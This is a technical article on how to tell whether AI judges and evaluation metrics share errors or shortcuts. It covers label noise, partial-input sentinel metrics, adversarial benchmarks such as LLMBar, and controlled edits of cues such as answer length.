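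The share of pairs in which both models accept both contradictory claims is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check finds six shared mistakes. It misses the other four because at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models don't share a contradiction.

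Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The check found between 71% and 98% of the shared mistakes in the models' raw answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a tendency to say yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. After the researchers removed that tendency by raising the threshold for a yes, the check found between 30% and 78%.

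The check misses a shared mistake when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are then consistent. Models trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely contradict themselves, so the count can be close to zero however many mistakes they share. The check can also count mistakes that don't exist if the pairs are badly written. When both claims in a pair are true, two models that accept both are right, but the check counts a shared mistake. The count gives a minimum, but the only maximum available without labels is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

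A researcher can run a similar check on pairwise judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. If one answer is better, a judge that picks whichever answer is shown first both times must be wrong once. Two judges that both do this on the same pair share a mistake. But two judges that always pick the longer answer would make all the same mistakes, and the check would find none of them, because each judge would pick the same answer in either order.

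## Why judges can agree with each other more than with the labels

Huang and colleagues' three trained judges agreed more closely with one another than with the labels. A shared shortcut could produce this pattern, but so could random errors in the labels if all three judges were good.

### How noisy labels produce the pattern

Suppose each label is the sum of a part S, which a reader could in principle work out from the answer, and a random error E, such as an annotator's slip. Label reliability, R, is the share of the variation in labels that comes from S:

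R = variance of S / (variance of S + variance of E)

If someone labelled all the answers again, with new slips, the two sets of labels would correlate at R.

A judge can't learn to predict E for new answers, because nothing in the text is related to it. Training pushes the judge towards the average label for answers of a given kind, and over many answers the slips cancel out. With enough data, a judge can therefore learn S and become more accurate than the labels it trained on. Errors that the labeller makes consistently, such as scoring long answers too highly, don't cancel out, so the judge learns them as part of S.

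Two judges that learn S perfectly give identical scores, so they correlate at 1. The correlation of each with the labels is:

variance of S / √[variance of S × (variance of S + variance of E)] = √R

If S is spread evenly over the scores 1 to 5, its variance is 2. Adding errors with a variance of 0.5 gives the labels a reliability of 0.8. Each judge then correlates with the labels at 0.89, even though neither uses a shortcut or makes any mistakes.

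If accidental errors reverse 18% of the labels in a set of two-way choices, two perfect judges will each match 82% of the labels and agree with each other on every item. Their error consistency would be 1, because that measure takes the labels as correct and so counts both judges as wrong on the same 18% of items.

Real judges don't learn S perfectly. Suppose they depart from it, but independently of each other and of the label errors. If r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the labels, their correlation with each other is then:

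r₁₂ = r₁ × r₂ / R

Psychologists use the same relationship, called the correction for attenuation, to adjust for unreliable tests. When the labels are perfectly reliable, R is 1 and the judges should correlate at r₁ × r₂.

### The Prometheus figures reworked

The table below applies this formula to the correlations that Huang and colleagues published. The "expected" column assumes perfectly reliable labels and judges with independent errors. The last column is the partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two judges after removing what the labels predict from both:

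partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

The expected and partial correlations are calculations from the published numbers, not results that Huang and colleagues reported.

| Pair | Expected | Observed | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing, and Vicuna, classifying | 0.70 | 0.961 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna, writing, and DeBERTa | 0.69 | 0.954 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna, classifying, and DeBERTa | 0.71 | 0.977 | 0.92 |
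| GPT-4 and Vicuna, writing | 0.61 | 0.630 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 and Vicuna, classifying | 0.63 | 0.627 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 and DeBERTa | 0.62 | 0.623 | 0.01 |

When one trained judge scores an answer higher than the answer's label would predict, the other two nearly always do the same. But GPT-4's correlations with the trained judges are almost exactly what independent errors would produce. With about 1,000 answers, partial correlations of 0.05 or less are too small to distinguish from zero.

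Huang and colleagues don't say whether their agreement table covers the answers graded with the training rubrics, those graded with new rubrics, or both. The calculation above uses the label correlations for the training rubrics, but using those for the new rubrics hardly changes the result. The average partial correlation among the trained judges rises from 0.88 to 0.89, and their average with GPT-4 rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

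### Why label noise isn't enough

Label noise could explain the trained judges' agreement with one another. Rearranging the formula gives the reliability each pair would need, R = r₁r₂/r₁₂, and the three pairs give 0.73, 0.72 and 0.72. Some reliability can always be found to fit one pair, but the three pairs could have given different values. We would expect such similar values if all three judges had learned nearly the same thing and the labels were that thing plus noise.

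The difficulty comes with GPT-4. If the labels are noisy, its correlation with them understates how well it tracks S, just as it does for the trained judges. GPT-4 should therefore agree with the trained judges more than it agrees with the labels. The next table shows the average correlations that different levels of reliability would produce:

| Label reliability | Among the trained judges | Between them and GPT-4 |
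|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Observed | 0.96 | 0.63 |

No row matches both observed figures. A label reliability of about 0.72 fits the figure for the trained judges but predicts 0.86 between them and GPT-4, where the table has 0.63. Perfectly reliable labels fit the GPT-4 figure but not the one for the trained judges.

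GPT-4's own inconsistency can't explain this gap, because it would lower GPT-4's correlations with the labels and with the judges in the same proportion. Uncertainty about which version of GPT-4 produced which figure also matters little. Kim and colleagues tested three versions on the answers with training rubrics, and all three correlated with the labels at between 0.742 and 0.754. That correlation would have to be about 0.54 to bring the prediction down to 0.63.

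The prediction of 0.86 depends on the assumption that the label noise is unrelated to GPT-4, which may be wrong because GPT-4 produced these labels.

### What could explain the rest

GPT-4 may share errors with its own labels, which are the scores it was aiming for when it wrote the answers. If GPT-4 has an odd idea of what a 2 looks like, that idea would affect both the answers it writes as 2s and the scores it later gives them. If the trained judges never learned this idea, GPT-4 would match the labels for a reason that the judges don't share. With a reliability of 0.72, GPT-4's scores would need to correlate at about 0.38 with the part of the labels that the judges treat as noise. That isn't impossible, but the judges had 100,000 examples from which to learn any consistent habit of GPT-4's.

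The trained judges may also be too weak to detect some of what GPT-4 detects. If an answer contains a subtle factual error that none of them can detect, all three will score the answer too high, while GPT-4, which is much larger, may catch the error. Size made little difference among the trained judges, though, since DeBERTa did about as well as the much larger Vicuna judges. Kim and colleagues' own judges, on the training rubrics, reached 0.860 with 7 billion parameters and 0.861 with 13 billion. If ability is the limit, overcoming it takes a much larger model.

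A shared shortcut would also fit the figures, since judges that relied on the same cue would make the same mistakes wherever the cue was misleading. GPT-4 never trained on these labels, so there is no reason to expect it to rely on that cue.

Resemblance to the reference answer is one candidate. Each Prometheus item comes with a model answer that deserves a 5, and GPT-4 wrote it in the same way as the answers to be graded. Kim and colleagues retrained their 7B judge with parts of the input missing:

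| Input | Training rubrics | New rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| No scoring rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 |

On the training rubrics, removing the criterion the judge was supposed to apply barely hurt its performance, while removing the reference answer hurt it a lot. A judge that mostly measured how closely an answer resembled the reference would behave like this. But comparing an answer with a good one is also a sensible way to grade, and GPT-4 wrote the instructions to suit the rubrics, so a judge could often guess the criterion from the instruction. Removing the criterion hurt performance more on new rubrics, where the judge couldn't have learned the criteria in training.

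The last possibility is a labelling convention, a rule that the labels follow but the grading instructions don't mention. For example, when told to write an answer worth 3, GPT-4 might regularly cover half the points in the reference. The trained judges could learn this, but GPT-4 as a grader would have no information about it. Following such a convention isn't a mistake by the standard of these labels.

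But a convention can't explain the figures by itself. If the judges had learned it exactly, it would be part of S, and the prediction for GPT-4 would still be 0.86. The judges would have to give the convention more weight than it has in the labels, perhaps because it is easier to spot than quality. A convention overweighted in this way is hard to distinguish from a shortcut.

New labels would help narrow this down. A researcher could take the answers on which all three judges differ from the label in the same direction and have several people grade them without seeing the original scores. If these graders mostly agree with the judges, the labels were wrong, but if they mostly side with the labels, the judges share a real error, whatever its cause.

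### The same pattern without a common label set

Judges can agree with one another more than with the labels even when nobody trained them together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of judge on 5,003 judgments, each applying one criterion to one text. Three were inexpensive general models, used with prompting alone: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five received the same criteria and no examples.

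The items formed nine panels, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, and seven used mostly ordered levels. For those seven, the researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The first two columns of figures below give the average agreement among the four judges (Jev and the three prompted judges) and between those judges and the labels.

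| Panel | Between judges | With labels | Jev's errors repeated | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 62.6% | 54.0% |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 59.7% | 37.4% |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 64.8% | 44.4% |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | 58.5% | 26.9% |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 67.5% | 33.3% |
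| Dialogue replies, Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 64.8% | 36.8% |
| Dialogue replies, PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 57.7% | 38.9% |

On all seven panels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the labels, and this remained true when the Decider replaced Jev. The judges had no disclosed set of training verdicts in common, but neither TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, nor the makers of the three prompted models have published their training data. The Decider trained partly on HelpSteer2's labels and partly on data labelled by a sibling of Luna. Even so, the pattern in Huang and colleagues' tables isn't limited to judges that a researcher has trained on one label set.

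### How often the judges repeated an error

The last two columns of the table show how often the three prompted judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated how many repeats to expect from independent errors by looking at how each prompted judge rated other items with the same criterion and label. Suppose Jev gives an essay a 2 for grammar when its label is 3. If Gemini gives a 2 to 60% of the other essays labelled 3 for grammar, its expected rate of repeating Jev's error is 60%.

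This baseline is stricter than random choice because it allows for judges that are all harsh in the same way. Agreement between judges exceeded it by amounts ranging from 8.6 percentage points on the essays to 34.2 on LFQA.

The comparison doesn't fully allow for differences between items with the same label. The researchers averaged the raters' scores and rounded halves up, so an essay that got a 2 and a 3 has the same label as one that got two 3s. An essay that Jev marks too low is more likely to be one of the weaker essays with its label, so other judges are more likely to mark it low too. Some of the excess agreement between judges may therefore come from correctly noticing that one essay is worse than another with the same label.

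The excess was largest where Jev was most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels, 84 in all. The prompted judges repeated Jev's answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these errors (96.0%), against an expected 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's answers, so falling back on a stronger model didn't help much. These cases were chosen to be extreme, so the table's rates for all of Jev's errors are a better guide to how often the judges fail together.

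### Low scores and disputed labels

Much of the disagreement with the labels came from judges that scored too low. Jev and the three prompted judges all averaged below the labels on six of the seven panels. The gap was widest on the essays, where they averaged 0.77 to 1.28 levels too low on a five-level scale. Raising all of Jev's essay scores by one level would have increased its exact matches with the labels from 13.4% to 50.4%.

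This difference lowers weighted kappa, though it would have had little effect on a Pearson correlation. A shared tendency to score low therefore raises the judges' measured agreement with one another and lowers their agreement with the labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters were following conventions missing from the written criteria. The essay raters had trained on work by school students learning English, while the judges had only the level descriptions and a note that level 5 meant "native-like facility". Scores for engaging replies also fit this explanation. The criterion was worded identically on two panels, yet the judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on PersonaChat and at most 0.31 too low on Topical-Chat. PersonaChat's raters gave the top level much more often, perhaps because they were comparing replies with others in the same collection. If so, these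 judges agreed because they all lacked a convention, whereas Huang and colleagues' judges may have agreed because they had all learned one.

The Decider doesn't fit this account well. It had the same criteria and no examples, but one version matched 51.0% of the essay labels exactly, about as often as the human raters matched each other (51.4%). The disclosed information about its training doesn't explain why.

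Disputed labels could explain many of the shared errors. When raters disagree, their average may be a poor guide to the right answer, and several judges can have good reason to differ from it. On the six panels with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed.

The researchers also examined 12 confident errors on HealthBench, a yes-or-no panel in which physicians had assessed chatbot replies. The physicians were unanimous on 11 of them, yet the prompted judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when ten were expected. The physicians' unanimity partly reflects how the items were selected. Most items had only two physicians, and items on which the physicians tied had been dropped before the study, so every remaining two-physician item was unanimous.

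Random label noise can't explain everything either. It would put judges above the label about as often as below it, but Jev scored below the label in 99.5% of its errors on the essays. Random noise would also cause more errors on disputed items than on unanimous ones, but on factual accuracy in LFQA, Jev matched 17.4% of the unanimous labels and 46.3% of the disputed ones. The first figure is rough because there were only 23 unanimous items.

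The labels look wrong for a group of 18 items. The criterion was whether a reply made good use of a given fact, but no fact had been given in these items. The raters marked all 18 as satisfying the criterion, and Jev marked 16 as failing it. Raters can all share an annotation habit like this even if it has little to do with the written criterion.

Besides unwritten conventions and disputed labels, Rao and Callison-Burch list overly literal reading, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks as possible causes, but say their data "cannot tell them apart".

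### How much another judge adds

Shared errors limit what developers can gain by combining judges. In a cascade, a cheap judge handles the items on which it is confident and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The cascade is more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge is right more often than the expensive one on the items it keeps. In the best cascade on HelpSteer2, Jev kept 193 of 352 items. Only Jev was right on 14 of these, and only Gemini would have been right on 12, so the cascade gained two items, or 0.6 points, over using Gemini for everything.

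With the inexpensive models as fallbacks, cascades that began with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test answers. Cascades that began with the Decider beat it by at most 1.7 points. The cascades still saved money, as most of those designed to match the best prompted judge cost less than half as much.

A jury that took the median verdict of the three prompted judges was never significantly more accurate than the best individual judge, and on the essays it was 12.8 points worse. It gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of the 84 most confident errors.

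A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have errors of equal variance v, and each pair of errors correlates at r, the variance of their average error is v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n. For independent judges it would be v/n. The panel's effective number of judges is therefore:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Kohli applied this to the nine prompted judges described earlier, whose errors correlated at 0.391 on average, and found that they counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the majority vote was right on 77.7% and the best judge on 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent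 judges of similar accuracy would have been right almost every time they all agreed.

Huang and colleagues' three trained judges have an average partial correlation of 0.88 on the Prometheus test. By the same formula, they count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.88), or about 1.1 judges. This estimate treats every departure from the labels as an error. If the labels are noisy, some of those departures are correct, and the judges may be better than this estimate implies, but a second judge would still add little to the first.

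The published correlations also show how well a weighted average of two judges could predict the labels. The Vicuna classifier alone has a correlation of 0.846 with the labels. With the best possible weights, adding DeBERTa raises this only to about 0.847, while adding GPT-4 raises it to about 0.89, even though GPT-4 is the weaker judge by this measure. GPT-4 also produced the labels, so part of its contribution may come from habits that shaped them, and the gain could be smaller against human scores.

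## Testing for the shortcut itself

Researchers calculate F1, kappa and the Pearson correlation from verdicts or scores, not from the text of the answers. Suppose two judges always pick the longer answer, and two others always pick the answer with more commas. Each pair agrees on 100% of the items, so a researcher can't tell from that figure which pair uses length and which uses commas. Adjusting for accuracy or for the labels doesn't help, because those adjustments don't use the text either. So the average partial correlation of 0.88 among Huang and colleagues' trained judges doesn't show what rule they share, if they share one.

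To identify the shortcut, a researcher has to compare the judges' verdicts with features of the text. The researcher can do this with existing test items, by training a judge that sees only part of each item or by measuring a simple feature such as length. It takes more work to write new items on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or to edit only the cue in existing items.

### A judge that sees only part of the input

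Machine translation researchers have used partial-input judges to check their own field. Their judges, called metrics, score translations. An annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks the metrics by how well they match human ratings. A metric may use the source text, the translation, and a reference translation written by a person. In 2024, Perrella and colleagues introduced three "sentinel" metrics that each take only one of these as input. They trained the sentinels on human ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2022.

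Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give an example of an error that such a metric can miss. The Italian for "We don't speak Italian" was translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", which is good English, so a judge that is given only the English can't detect the error.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) ranked 26 metrics on English-to-German translations from the 2024 competition, using four statistics. Global Pearson is one correlation across the translations of all passages. Segment-wise Pearson averages the correlations calculated separately for each passage. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that the metric orders as people did, including ties. Pairwise difference Pearson, which DiIanni and Deutsch propose, is one correlation across the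 score differences between translations of the same passage, pooled from all passages.

| Statistic | Translation only | Source only | Reference only | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-wise Pearson | 0.298 (11th) | 0 (25th) | 0 (25th) | 0.419 |
| Global Pearson | 0.306 (10th) | 0.262 (13th) | 0.246 (15th) | 0.459 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.517 (6th) | 0.429 (25th) | 0.429 (25th) | 0.542 |
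| Pairwise difference Pearson | 0.223 (16th) | 0 (25th) | 0 (25th) | 0.443 |

A sentinel judge that saw only the translation, not the source text, came sixth out of 26 by pairwise accuracy. Calling every pair a tie scores 0.429 on this measure. The best metric scores 0.113 higher and the sentinel 0.088 higher, so the sentinel achieves 78% of the best metric's improvement even though it cannot check the translation's meaning against the source.

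The source-only sentinel scores translations using only the source passage. Its global correlation of 0.262 is still higher than that of BERTScore (0.201), which compares each translation with the reference. Since the sentinel gives every translation of a passage the same score, its correlation must come from predicting which passages are hard to translate. A pointwise AI judge could similarly predict which questions tend to attract poor answers, so it is worth training a question-only judge as well as an answer-only one. The Prometheus data largely prevent this shortcut, because GPT-4 wrote one answer at each score for every instruction.

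DiIanni and Deutsch suppose that the translation-only sentinel mostly detects problems of fluency and style. To see why its rank varied so much, they built artificial metrics that each detected one category of error perfectly. Pairwise accuracy tended to rank metrics higher if they detected categories with many errors, while their own statistic tended to rank metrics higher if they detected categories with serious errors. A judge that detects many small flaws in style would therefore look better by pairwise accuracy.

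They chose their statistic partly because it ranked the sentinels low, so the sentinel's 16th place isn't independent evidence that it is a poor judge. The statistic does have some separate support. On 2023 English-to-German data, it ranked two further rounds of human ratings first and second, while pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

These rankings all compare metrics with human ratings, so they don't show how closely the sentinels resemble the leading metrics. The translation-only sentinel correlates with human ratings at 0.306, and XCOMET, the best metric by global Pearson, at 0.459. Given those two figures, the correlation between the sentinel and XCOMET could be anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.99, so a researcher has to correlate their scores directly.

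For AI judges, the researcher would train an answer-only judge on the same labels as the full judges. Suppose two full judges correlate at 0.95, and each correlates at 0.90 with the answer-only judge. The partial correlation between the full judges, controlling for the answer-only judge's scores, is then 0.74. If each full judge correlated at only 0.60 with the answer-only judge, the partial correlation would be 0.92, and what the answer-only judge learned would explain little of their agreement.

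Kim and colleagues came close to running this test when they retrained their Prometheus judge without the scoring rubric. The published correlations with the labels imply only that the judges trained with and without the rubric correlated at 0.44 or more. A measured correlation near 1 between the two would suggest that the judge trained with the rubric made little use of it.

A high correlation with a partial-input judge suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one. Fluent translations are often also correct, because better translation systems tend to produce translations that are both. If fluency and correctness correlate at 0.8 across a test, a perfect judge of correctness will correlate at 0.8 with a perfect judge of fluency, even though it ignores fluency. A partial-input judge can also find real mistakes. For example, it can recognize that "7 × 8 = 54" is wrong without seeing the question.

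The 2025 competition provides more direct evidence of a problem. Research teams contributed test sets designed to expose particular weaknesses, and Lavie and colleagues report that automatic evaluation systems are still susceptible to fluent text that has little to do with the source. The competition also used the source-only and translation-only sentinels as official baselines.

### Comparing judges with simple features

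A partial-input judge can show that the answer alone predicts the verdicts, but not which features of the answer predict them. The researcher can look for these by measuring particular features, such as length, and correlating them with each judge's scores.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) did this for metrics that score summaries and dialogue without a reference answer. These metrics are older and much smaller than today's AI judges, but the method also applies to them. One of the features was density, the average length of the stretches a summary copies from the article. Copying tends to keep a summary faithful to its source, but density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

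The table gives some of the correlations they found. FactCC and DAE are faithfulness metrics, and USL-H is a dialogue quality metric that they tested on three collections of conversations.

| Metric and data | Correlation with people | Correlation with feature |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC, news summaries | 0.36 | 0.59 (density) |
| DAE, news summaries | 0.38 | 0.76 (density) |
| USL-H, PersonaChat | 0.50 | 0.51 (length) |
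| USL-H, Topical-Chat | 0.32 | 0.36 (length) |
| USL-H, DailyDialog | 0.09 | −0.21 (length) |

FactCC and DAE scores correlate more strongly with density than with human judgments. If the two metrics had nothing in common except density, their scores would still correlate at about 0.45, the product of their correlations with density (0.59 × 0.76). If the observed correlation between them were 0.60, holding density fixed would reduce it by about half, to 0.29.

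The same adjustment applies to a metric's agreement with people. Durmus and colleagues found that density correlated with human ratings about as well as DAE did. If both correlations were 0.38, DAE's falls to about 0.15 once density is held fixed.

USL-H gives higher scores to longer replies on two datasets and to shorter ones on the third, which a simple preference for length would not explain. It may be responding to something else that occurs in longer replies in some conversations and in shorter ones in others. This reversal is a good reason to check a suspected cue on more than one dataset.

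Durmus and colleagues also used human ratings of 16 summarisation systems to test whether the metrics could rank the systems by faithfulness. They looked separately at a group of faithful systems that copied little. Density varies less within this group, so looking at it separately roughly controls for density. The table shows the percentage of pairs of systems that each method ranked correctly.

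| Method | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| FactCC-Electra | 77.9 | 27.7 |
| Trained to ignore density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

The trained metrics did about as well as density on all pairs, and both failed on the smaller group, where guessing would get 50%. The last row shows a new metric built on the language model Electra. The researchers trained a second component to predict density from the model's internal representation, while adjusting the model to make that prediction fail. The new metric did better than FactCC-Electra in both columns. This improvement is stronger evidence than the correlations because it came after the researchers tried to remove the suspected cue. However, the second column covers only some of the 16 systems, so each percentage there is based on few comparisons.

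How well a simple feature matches human ratings depends a lot on the test. chrF, for example, counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. On the 2024 English-to-German data, it ranked between 20th and 25th out of 26 on DiIanni and Deutsch's four statistics. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that chrF and two other measures not trained on human ratings were in the top three groups for scoring individual passages, ahead of trained metrics that had recently performed well. The 2025 test used longer, harder texts and covered 16 language pairs, many of them new. The organisers call the result surprising and don't yet have a full explanation.

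For judges that pick between two answers, a researcher can control for length by keeping only pairs whose answers differ in length by, say, 10% or less. If kappa between two judges is 0.85 on all pairs and 0.40 on these, length may account for much of their agreement. But answers of similar length may also be harder to tell apart, which could lower kappa too. The researcher should compare kappa on these pairs with kappa on equally difficult pairs whose answers differ more in length.

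Judges that give scores can show the same effect. If two reward models' scores each had a 0.70 correlation with response length, about as high as for some of the models Singhal and colleagues studied, their scores would have a 0.49 correlation with each other even if the models had nothing else in common.

Some tests lack the items this method needs. In *JudgmentBench*, the better output was almost always the longer one, so there are very few pairs in which the shorter output is better. Holding length fixed can also remove real differences in quality. Researchers can only measure cues that somebody has thought of.

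### Items on which the shortcut fails

Durmus and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that predicts human ratings on the usual test items but not on a carefully constructed set. This definition suggests a stricter test. If a metric relies on the feature, its scores on the constructed set will still follow the feature but will no longer match human ratings.

LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to judges. Each item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. In the benchmark's four adversarial sets, the incorrect answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more fluent. In one of these, the Neighbor set, the incorrect answer responds to a similar but different instruction, so a judge has to check each answer against the user's instruction. The benchmark also has a Natural set, in which the incorrect answers were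 not designed to look better.

Huang and colleagues ran the four released judges on LLMBar. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with scores for DeBERTa that appear only in the preprint by Huang and colleagues:

| Set | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | DeBERTa | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
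| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 42.4 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 75.0 |

On the Neighbor set, the four released judges score between 16.5% and 23.1%. A judge that was merely weak or erratic should score near 50%, the score for guessing between the two answers, so results this low suggest that something about the wrong answers led the judges to choose them. Frequent ties could also lower the scores, if the judges could call ties, but a judge that otherwise guessed would have to call a tie on 54% of the pairs to score 23.1%.

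The scores also guarantee that any two of the four judges were both wrong on at least 54% of the Neighbor pairs. This overlap doesn't establish that they used the same cue, because the incorrect answer was often both longer and more fluent. One judge might have preferred it for its length and another for its fluency. LLMBar can show that a judge favors surface quality, but not which surface features it favors.

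These four judges were trained on different label sets, so a shortcut they all share need not come from common labels. This is a problem for the argument from agreement, because Huang and colleagues' trained judges could have had the same weakness without learning it from the labels they shared.

However, the four judges are related. GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM and Prometheus and helped to make those for Auto-J. All four judges are also built on Llama models or on Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned Llama model. Their common weakness could come from a bias in GPT-4's judgments, from the base models, or from a preference for polished text in most sets of labels. GPT-4 scored 64.2% on the Neighbor set when it judged the pairs itself, so if the labels are responsible, the judges must have learned a cruder rule than GPT-4 uses.

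DeBERTa isn't a Llama model, but it also scored well below 50% on three of the adversarial sets, so the Llama family is less likely to explain the whole problem. In the preprint, Huang and colleagues emphasise instead that DeBERTa did better than the larger judges. They suggest that a model trained to generate fluent, wordy text also comes to prefer it when judging.

The results support this only partly. DeBERTa leads JudgeLM by 3.8 points on the Neighbor set, or about five of the 134 pairs, which could easily be chance. Its lead on GPTInst is larger, at 16.3 points. But DeBERTa doesn't generate text and still chose the wrong answer in most Neighbor pairs, so a habit learned from generating text can't be the only cause.

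The preprint also leaves unclear what data this DeBERTa judge was trained on. It describes the judge as fine-tuned "on LLMBar", which may just mean that the researchers tested it on LLMBar. If they trained it on LLMBar's own pairs, its scores aren't comparable with the others. The published version leaves out both DeBERTa's scores and the explanation based on text generation.

A researcher can test whether two judges share a shortcut by measuring both their agreement and their accuracy on items where the cue favors the wrong answer. If both follow the cue, they will still agree while their accuracy falls. If only one does, they will agree less often. For example, a judge with 20% accuracy and one with 80% can agree on at most 40% of the items. Huang and colleagues could have run their three trained judges on LLMBar and published how often they agreed, which would have been a much better test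 of a common shortcut than agreement on the JudgeLM test.

### Editing the cue alone

Adversarial items usually differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so a researcher who wants to find out whether one cue affects a judge's verdicts has to change only that cue. Xu and Gao did this by moving the point where an agent's written reasoning stopped, and Kumar and colleagues did it by adding "I am a woman" to one copy of an answer.

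For length, a researcher could run the test as follows:

1. Record each judge's verdict on 200 pairs of answers.
2. Pad the losing answer with sentences that repeat what it already contains.
3. Make a control version by rewording the losing answer without changing its length.
4. Have people check that neither edit has made the answer better.
5. Run the judges again and count how many verdicts change in favour of the edited answer.

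The control matters because some judges change their verdicts after almost any edit. Suppose padding flips 60 of the 200 verdicts and rewording flips 16. The difference of 44 verdicts, or 22% of the pairs, is a better estimate of the effect of the extra length than the full 60. Padding usually makes an answer slightly worse, so a switch to the padded answer is probably a mistake.

The researcher should count the flips separately for each judge and then check whether they fall on the same pairs. The figures below are invented:

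| | Second judge flips | Second judge holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge flips | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| First judge holds | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Each judge flips on 30% of the pairs. If the flips were unrelated, both judges would flip on about 18 of the same pairs, but here they do so on 50. That would be good evidence that length affects the two judges in similar ways. Some of the overlap could come from close calls, where a small push can change any judge's verdict, so the researcher should also compare pairs on which the judges were initially equally confident.

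If the judges give scores, the researcher can measure how much each judge's score changes after the edit and correlate the judges' changes across answers. This works especially well for judges that output decimals, because the edit can change a score without changing any verdict.

On the Prometheus test, the most obvious cue to edit is the graded answer's resemblance to the reference answer. The researcher could leave the graded answer alone and reword the reference, checking that the new version is equally good and covers the same points. A judge that compares the content should give nearly the same score as before. If all three of Huang and colleagues' trained judges lowered their scores for the same answers, they would very likely share a rule that depends on wording.

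An edit can show that a judge responds to a cue, but not where the judge learned to do so. To find out, a researcher could repeat the edits on judges with the same base model but different training labels. Another option is to change the labels so that the cue no longer predicts them, train a new judge on them, and see whether it still responds to the cue.

### Similar verdicts, different rules

The result of testing one judge in this way may not hold for the others, even if all of them were trained on the same labels and agree closely on ordinary items. The clearest example is the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, which differed only in the starting weights of the new classifier and the order of the training items.

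Pairs of copies gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the 9,815 in-domain items. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 items and all 100 were wrong on 526. At about 84% accuracy, this agreement implies an error consistency of at least 0.74, so the copies shared far more mistakes than independent models would. Under the argument from agreement, this would mean that they had learned the same rule.

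McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set built to expose specific shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any sentence that contains all its words. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". The copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on items where this shortcut gives the wrong answer and the shared words aren't in one unbroken sequence. On the items with subject and object swapped, the weakest copy scored 0% and the strongest 66.2%, so the two can have agreed on at most 33.8% of them.

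The copies' results were reasonably consistent in HANS's other five main categories. A researcher who had tested only those would have missed the difference. An adversarial test can reveal that two judges use different rules only if it includes items on which those rules give different verdicts, so it helps to start with several suspected cues.

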